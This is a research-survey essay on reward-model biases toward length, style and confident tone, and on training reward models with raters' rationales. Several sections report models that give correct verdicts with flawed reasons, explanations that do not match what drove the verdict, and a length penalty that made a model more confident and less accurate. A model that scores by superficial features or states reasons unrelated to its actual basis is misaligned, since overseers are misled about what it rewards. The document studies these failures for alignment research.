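A small edit worked because the researchers could find the votes responsible. The edit replaced the voters' preference with a safety standard rather than correcting mistakes, since the voters may well have wanted the unsafe answer. A developer has good reason to make that change, but no analysis of the labels can justify it by itself. Reversing the same votes also changed the rankings on Chatbot Arena, where 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

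Bharadwaj and colleagues added new labeled pairs instead of reversing existing labels. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the other answer as the preferred one. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature changed the reward models as follows, in percentage points with 95% ranges.

| Feature | Change in how often models favoured it | Change in disagreement with people |
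|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Agreeableness | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but it clearly fell only for vagueness and jargon. The models chose the longer answer less often, but did not agree much more with people about when to choose it. Training against structure and agreeableness may have done harm, since the models had not favoured either more than people did. Their average scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed.

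### Taking length and style out of the reward

Other methods leave the labels alone and separate style from quality inside the reward model. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) treats the reward as the sum of two parts:

$$r(x,y) = r_q(x,y) + \rho \cdot \text{len}(y)$$

The first part, $r_q$, is meant to measure quality, and the second is a fixed multiple of the answer's length. During training, the length term accounts for some of the longer answers' wins, so $r_q$ is less likely to rise with length. The method also balances the training data between pairs in which the longer answer won and pairs in which it lost. Like LMSYS's style control, the method may remove credit for useful content.

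Models trained with such corrections can do well when the evaluation also adjusts for length. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), training with a corrected reward produced the best length-controlled win rate of the methods compared, but another method had a higher raw win rate. Which result matters more depends on whether readers wanted the extra length.

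Removing length as a shortcut can leave others in place. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) studies DPO on pairs whose preferred and rejected answers come from different models. Adjusting DPO for length helped, but one pair of models with little difference in length still gave poor results. A simple classifier could tell those two models' answers apart by formatting such as bold text and hash marks. The paper doesn't prove that formatting caused the poor results, because no experiment varied formatting alone.

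A correction for length bias can also work across prompts but leave a bias among answers to the same prompt. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Lamparth and colleagues re-examine a method that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a pool of answers to many prompts. A reward model that picks the best answer, however, compares only answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, after the correction, the four strongest of the five reward models they tested favoured shorter answers on one benchmark, and all five favoured longer answers on another.

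Their own experiment shows how correcting a bias can move it elsewhere. While training Llama 3.2 3B, they subtracted a penalty from each answer's reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) it contained. The table compares training with no penalty and with the largest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
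| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The model's answers became shorter, more confident and less often correct. Lamparth and colleagues explain that a length penalty discourages hedges because they add words, and that reward models already tend to favour confident answers. Shorter answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which might explain some of the lost accuracy. Scores on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

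Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably detect whether a correction to a reward model's bias will work, even with perfect knowledge of each answer's quality. Their proof keeps the reward model, the correction and the test answers the same and varies only the language model trained afterwards. Depending on that model, the correction can succeed, succeed with a side effect, shift the bias to another feature or overshoot. To find out which, developers have to train a model, or at least select answers, with the corrected reward, then measure both quality and features that the correction didn't target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on such corrections and found that none had done all of this or measured the confidence of the resulting answers.

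## Training reward models on raters' explanations

Corrections for length and style don't use the explanations, or rationales, that raters write for their choices. A rationale could add information that the label lacks. In the summer example, the comment "more accurate" indicates that the rater wanted accuracy, and a reward model that took this into account might give less credit to length. That depends on how training uses the comment and whether the comment is true.

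### Three uses of a rationale

The most direct use is to have the reward model write an explanation before its verdict. Wang and colleagues trained a model this way on the justifications that people had written for HelpSteer2. The model reads a prompt $x$ and two answers $a$ and $b$, then learns to reproduce the rater's explanation $e$ followed by the verdict $v$:

$$L = -\log \pi(e \mid x,a,b) - \log \pi(v \mid x,a,b,e)$$

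$L$ is the loss, which training minimizes, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to a piece of text. The first term falls as the model gets better at writing what raters write, even when a rater's explanation had nothing to do with the choice.

A rationale can also add a second task to ordinary preference training. In *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, Just, Jin and colleagues (2024) added a term to the DPO loss:

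$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \gamma \log \pi(r \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

$L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the ordinary loss, which falls as the model makes the winning answer $y_w$ more probable relative to the losing answer $y_l$. The new term falls as the model gets better at predicting the rationale $r$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of this term. The model is told which answer won before it predicts the rationale, so the new term doesn't test whether the label is right. Just and colleagues used a language model, not people, to write the rationale for each label. In most experiments, it was the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that they then trained.

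Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, instead used a rationale to find out which features matter. Their reward is a weighted sum of known features, and they trained it on comparisons of whole items and of single features:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{items}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{features}}$$

A person choosing between two mushrooms, for example, also says which one has the better colour. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how much these feature comparisons count. The method then assumes that any feature the person didn't mention was irrelevant, so it swaps the unmentioned features between the two items, keeps the label and adds the result to the training data. If a person prefers an item with features (0, 1) to one with features (10, 2) and mentions only the first feature, the method adds a pair in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1).

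If the mentioned features contribute $m$ to the winner's lead and the unmentioned ones contribute $u$, the lead is $m + u$ in the original pair and $m - u$ in the swapped one. Both pairs have the same label, so their combined loss is smallest when $u$ is zero. Adding the swapped pair therefore pushes the weights of unmentioned features towards zero.

Peng and colleagues tested this on choices of mushrooms and flights. The reward model became accurate after fewer comparisons, especially when only a few features counted. For the flight task, GPT-4 converted descriptions written by people into lists of features. In a further study, 36 people applied a scoring rule they had been given, so they knew which features counted. The results show that correct reasons speed up learning, but the studies didn't test whether people can identify what drives their own choices.

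The swap is also harder with text. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a property such as toxicity may be difficult to exchange between two pieces of writing. Even after a clean swap, the original label might no longer be correct. In the lawyers' experiment, many of the original labels would have been wrong after researchers reversed which answer was longer.

### What 100 comparisons would teach

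An invented example shows how the three uses differ. In each of 100 comparisons, one answer is accurate, the other is wrong, and the answers differ in length. Every rater gives "more accurate" as the reason.

| | Rater chose the accurate answer | Rater chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer is longer | 45 | 5 |
| Accurate answer is shorter | 30 | 20 |

In 20 comparisons, raters chose the longer, wrong answer and called it more accurate. A reward model that sees only the labels, and has one weight for accuracy and one for length, would fit them exactly with these values:

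$$w_{\text{acc}} + w_{\text{len}} = \log\frac{45}{5} = 2.20 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{acc}} - w_{\text{len}} = \log\frac{30}{20} = 0.41$$

This model's weights are 1.30 on accuracy and 0.90 on length. It would favour the longer of two equally accurate answers 71% of the time.

A model that writes its reason before its verdict would learn to write "more accurate" every time. Because the phrase is the same in all 100 comparisons, it doesn't help the model choose between answers, and the verdicts would still depend on length. Someone who read only the explanations would have no reason to suspect that the model was scoring length.

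More specific reasons could help in the 75 comparisons where the rater was right, because the model would have to learn which facts raters had noticed. In the 20 comparisons where the rater was wrong, more specific reasons would train the model to describe mistakes as facts.

The added loss term would change little here. $L_{\text{DPO}}$ would still favour the longer, wrong answer in those 20 comparisons, and the rationale would be trivial to predict, since it is always "more accurate". A richer rationale could affect the model's answers indirectly, because the same network writes both answers and rationales. But nothing in the formula makes a richer rationale lower the probability of a wrong answer.

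The swap would do better. No rater mentions length, so each comparison gets a copy with the two answers' lengths swapped. The longer answer then wins 100 of the 200 comparisons, so the weight on length falls to zero. The accurate answer wins 150, which gives accuracy a weight of 1.10.

This works only if someone other than the rater determines which answer is accurate. If developers ask the raters, each rater will name the answer they chose. The model's measure of accuracy would then depend on length in the same way as the original labels, with weights of 1.30 and 0.90, and the preference for length would remain as part of a feature called "accuracy". Peng and colleagues avoided this problem because people agree on the colour of a mushroom.

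### Human justifications against bare labels

Wang and colleagues compared training on rationales with training on labels alone. They trained one version of Llama 3.1 70B to read a pair of answers and give only the number of the better one, and another to write a full justification, like those humans had written, ending in a verdict. They tested both on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known preferred answers.

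| RewardBench category | Trained on the bare label | Trained on full justifications |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| Chat-Hard (good answers against great ones) | 80.0 | 82.2 |
| Safety | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Reasoning (mathematics and code) | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Overall | 90.0 | 88.1 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can infer on its own why an answer is better, and that this is more effective than relying on people's explanations. They caution that they had only about 6,600 tasks, all from general use, with free-form explanations. A larger dataset, a different subject or more structured explanations might give a different result.

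Wang and colleagues also trained a version on a short statement of which answer was better, without the rater's explanation. It scored 88.4, so most of the loss appeared even then. Much of the training of a model that has to produce sentences goes into wording, while the bare-label model is trained only on the choice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the justifications did harm by misreporting why raters chose as they did.

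Another possible cause is that few of the training tasks resembled the mathematics and coding problems in the Reasoning category, which accounts for about 1.5 of the 1.9 points lost overall. The justifications improved the score on Chat-Hard, the category Wang and colleagues consider closest to what their raters did. This is some evidence that the justifications contained useful information, although part of Chat-Hard uses GPT-4's judgements as the correct answers.

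To test whether unfaithful reasons are harmful, researchers would need two sets of explanations for the same labels, matched in length and style. One set would name the features that affected the raters' choices, and the other would name plausible features that didn't.

### Reward models that reason before judging

Most of the newer work uses reinforcement learning instead of imitation. A generative reward model writes its own critique of two answers and then gives a verdict. It earns a reward when the verdict matches the label. Because there are only two possible verdicts, it can often match the label even when its critique is poor.

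In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models gave flawed critiques alongside correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, whose raters wrote detailed feedback. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points differed too much from those in the human critique. Critiques were flawed in 26% of correct verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small specialised reward model.

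Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a stricter measure in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split each human explanation into separate points, then had another model match these one-to-one with the reasons a reward model gave. The best of 19 models released by early 2026 recovered only about 40% of the human points. The figure is hard to interpret without a human benchmark, since two careful raters could also choose the same answer for different reasons.

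One of their examples resembles the problem with raters. A user wanted advertisements of no more than 100 characters for a product called Tips. One answer had the heading "Under 100 Characters". OpenAI's o3-mini credited the answer for this heading and its emoji. The larger o3 checked the lengths and noted that the other answer never named the product. Both models chose the same answer as the human rater, but o3-mini gave none of the rater's four reasons, while o3 gave three.

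Training on labels alone can make a model's reasons worse. In the same study, a model recovered 21% of the human points after this training, down from 25%. Reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and reasons based only on format, length or tone also became more common. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a 14-billion-parameter model. Its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with the wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. An 8-billion-parameter model showed almost no change on the same data.

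Both studies then rewarded the model only when its verdict matched the label and its reasons matched a reference. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiplies the two scores:

$$R = R_{\text{reasons}} \times R_{\text{label}}$$

With this reward, the share of human points recovered rose to 37%, and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, turned human critiques into written rubrics. For each pair of answers, one model lists the points that a good critique should cover. Another model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the reward model's critique. The critique's score is:

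$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

Here $m$, $u$ and $e$ are the numbers of matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with three matched points, one missing and one incorrect scores 0.67. The reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 plus a bonus proportional to $q$ for a correct one. Only 12,000 of the 60,000 training comparisons had human critiques, so the rubric writer also had to learn to produce rubrics for the rest.

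The table compares reinforcement learning on labels alone with training that also rewarded the reasons. Each row gives average accuracy on that study's own benchmarks, so the rows aren't comparable with each other.

| Study and model | Who supplied the reference reasons | Labels alone | Labels and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qwen3 30B | People | 80.3 | 84.6 |
| *EnGRICH*, Gemma 3 12B | People for a fifth of the data, learned rubrics for the rest | 67.4 | 70.3 |
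| *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Qwen 7B | People for part of the data, predicted scores for the rest | 61.6 | 63.4 |
| *R-Align*, Qwen3 14B | Gemini 3 Pro, which summarised human feedback where it existed | 76.4 | 78.0 |

(The third study prints 64.8 instead of 63.4, but its seven benchmark scores average 63.4.)

These gains show that human explanations contain useful information, although the HelpSteer2 result might suggest otherwise. How they are used seems to matter. When *EnGRICH* trained models only to imitate human critiques, a small Qwen model's average accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.4%. Training it with reinforcement learning on labels instead raised accuracy to 65.9%, but that training used all 60,000 comparisons, while imitation used only the 12,000 with critiques.

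Better reasons from a reward model may also improve the language model trained with it. Lai and colleagues trained the same language model separately with two reward models that had almost equal accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%. The first gave the wrong reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts and the second for 40%. The language model got worse with the first and improved with the second. The two reward models differed in other ways too, so their reasons may not have caused these results.

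None of these methods would fix the 20 wrong labels in the invented example. A model would get no reward for correctly pointing out the mistake and choosing the shorter answer, but it would get the full reward for calling the longer, wrong answer "more accurate", because that matches both the label and the human reason. *EnGRICH* might even spread the problem, because for comparisons without human critiques it rewards rubrics that score critiques more highly when their verdicts match the label. If the label is wrong, this favours rubrics that support the wrong answer.

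A reward model can also give the same reasons as raters without basing its verdict on them. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a model rewarded only for its reasons learned to give verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding it for matching the preference label as well made it accurate, but a model can still name the right reasons and choose the answer by its length whenever length predicts the label.

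### Tests of reliance on length and tone

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* comes closest to testing whether stated reasons reduce a preference for length. Wang and colleagues used two reward models, one trained with human critiques and one on labels alone, to train copies of the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The copy trained with the critique-based reward model wrote shorter answers. On average, four LLM judges preferred its answers 52% of the time and the other copy's 39% of the time, with the rest tied.

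This suggests that the reward model trained on critiques rewarded length less. But the length of another model's answers is an indirect measure, since a reward model that penalized repetition or irrelevance would also shorten them. The reward model's own critiques also used words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "detailed" less often.

Just and colleagues found a much larger effect on length. The table compares the answers in the training data with those their models wrote after training.

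| Training data | Preferred answers | Rejected answers | Output after DPO | Output after DPO with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | 784 | 978 | 2,021 | 364 |
| UltraFeedback | 1,305 | 1,124 | 2,066 | 1,299 |

The training answers' lengths are in characters, and the outputs' lengths appear to be too. On UltraFeedback, rationales brought the outputs close to the length of the preferred answers. On Orca, the outputs were less than half as long as the preferred answers, so the rationales did more than remove an unwanted preference for length. Just and colleagues observe that answers became much shorter when the rationales mentioned conciseness. The model may have replaced a preference for long answers with one for short answers. Learning to write short explanations might also have shortened its answers, whatever the explanations said.

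The shorter answers weren't less accurate. A model trained on Orca scored 35.7% on trivia questions when its training data included rationales and 34.9% when it didn't. With UltraFeedback, the scores were 33.1% and 31.5%. The content of the rationales also mattered. A model trained on rationales shuffled between examples won less than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original rationales, and a model trained on rationales with their meaning reversed won 10%. These tests show that bad rationales do harm, but they don't show that training on good rationales makes a model judge answers by the qualities described in them.

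There is less evidence about tone. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* found that rewarding human-like reasons returned the share of reasons based only on format, length or tone to about its level before training. That result covers only the reasons the model wrote. In the same study, accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark partly designed to detect biases towards style, rose from 84.9% to 87.1%, but the overall score also depends on recognising small differences in content.

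Researchers could run a more direct test with the rewritten answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues used to compare reward models with people. This would involve training two reward models on the same labels, one with rationales and one without, and comparing how often each gives a higher score to the longer, vaguer or more assertive version of the same answer.

### When the reason and the label conflict

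If developers find that a rater called a wrong answer "more accurate", they can either keep the label and treat the reason as an explanation of it, or treat accuracy as the target and change the label.

Keeping the label makes most sense when raters are judging answers to their own questions. They know better than any checker what they needed, and their reasons can show which of the many differences between the answers mattered. A developer couldn't have learned from the label alone that the rater who chose a plan for a cycling trip did so because its list was easier to follow. Reasons about length may be especially useful, since people who asked for shorter answers in PRISM also rewarded length less.

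This policy fails when the label is mistaken, because the explanation then consists of reasons for the wrong choice. The risk is greater when a model writes the explanation after being told which answer won. A model told that the long answer about summer had won would have to produce a reason for preferring it, and might well make up a scientific advantage.

In the benchmark that Lai and colleagues built for *R-Align*, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons for PPE-Preference, a set of comparisons that had labels but no explanations. It wrote them after seeing which answer had won. When it judged the same comparisons without the labels, it agreed with them only 62.7% of the time. For more than a third of the pairs, it had therefore justified a verdict it would not have reached itself. Some of those labels may be right and Gemini wrong, but we can't tell which from its explanations.

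Lai and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether other models' reasons matched its own. Unsurprisingly, it had the lowest rate of wrong reasons of any model they tested.

Changing the label makes the most sense when raters are judging on behalf of other people, their instructions put truth first, and someone can check the facts. In the invented example, correcting all 25 wrong labels would make the accurate answer win every comparison. The accurate answer is the longer one in half of the comparisons, so length would no longer help predict the label.

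Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, come close to this policy by making the stated criteria the training target. They used a language model to extract principles, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", from human feedback on single answers in HelpSteer3. The model had to quote the words that supported each principle. They kept a principle only if all the other reviewers of the answer had mentioned something similar, which reduced about 1.2 million principles to 100,000. Three volunteers checked a sample, and their majority verdict agreed with the extraction 88.9% of the time.

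The reward model learns to predict whether an answer satisfies a given principle, and a user can choose the principle when using the model. It can therefore score accuracy separately from clarity or completeness. Models trained this way could outperform Bradley–Terry reward models when both were trained on matched data.

But the raters still judge whether an answer is accurate. If three raters all believe that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun, the consensus filter will keep their mistake. It only removes errors that raters don't share, so it will also keep any shared errors caused by an answer's impressive length or confident tone. To reward truth, developers need accuracy judgements from a source independent of the raters.

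That source doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a checker replaces all 100 labels and is right 75% of the time, as often as the raters, but makes mistakes that have nothing to do with length. The weight on length would fall to zero and the weight on accuracy would be 1.10. A checker who was right equally often but shared the raters' tendency to trust longer answers would leave the weights unchanged.

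Correcting labels can also override what raters legitimately wanted. A rater may write "more accurate" as a stock phrase after choosing an answer because it was easier to use, and a small error in a thorough answer may matter less than what a shorter one leaves out. Such a correction imposes a standard on raters, as Movva and colleagues did when they reversed votes against proper refusals. Developers have to decide how much accuracy should count, and one rater's two-word comment is weak evidence for that decision.

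Developers could resolve some of these conflicts by showing raters evidence of the mistake and asking them to judge the comparison again. A rater who changes their vote was probably trying to judge accuracy and got it wrong. A rater who keeps it had another reason, or gives accuracy less weight than their comment implied, and can say which. In the invented example, raters would make 25 extra judgements, but someone would first have to check the facts in all 100 comparisons.
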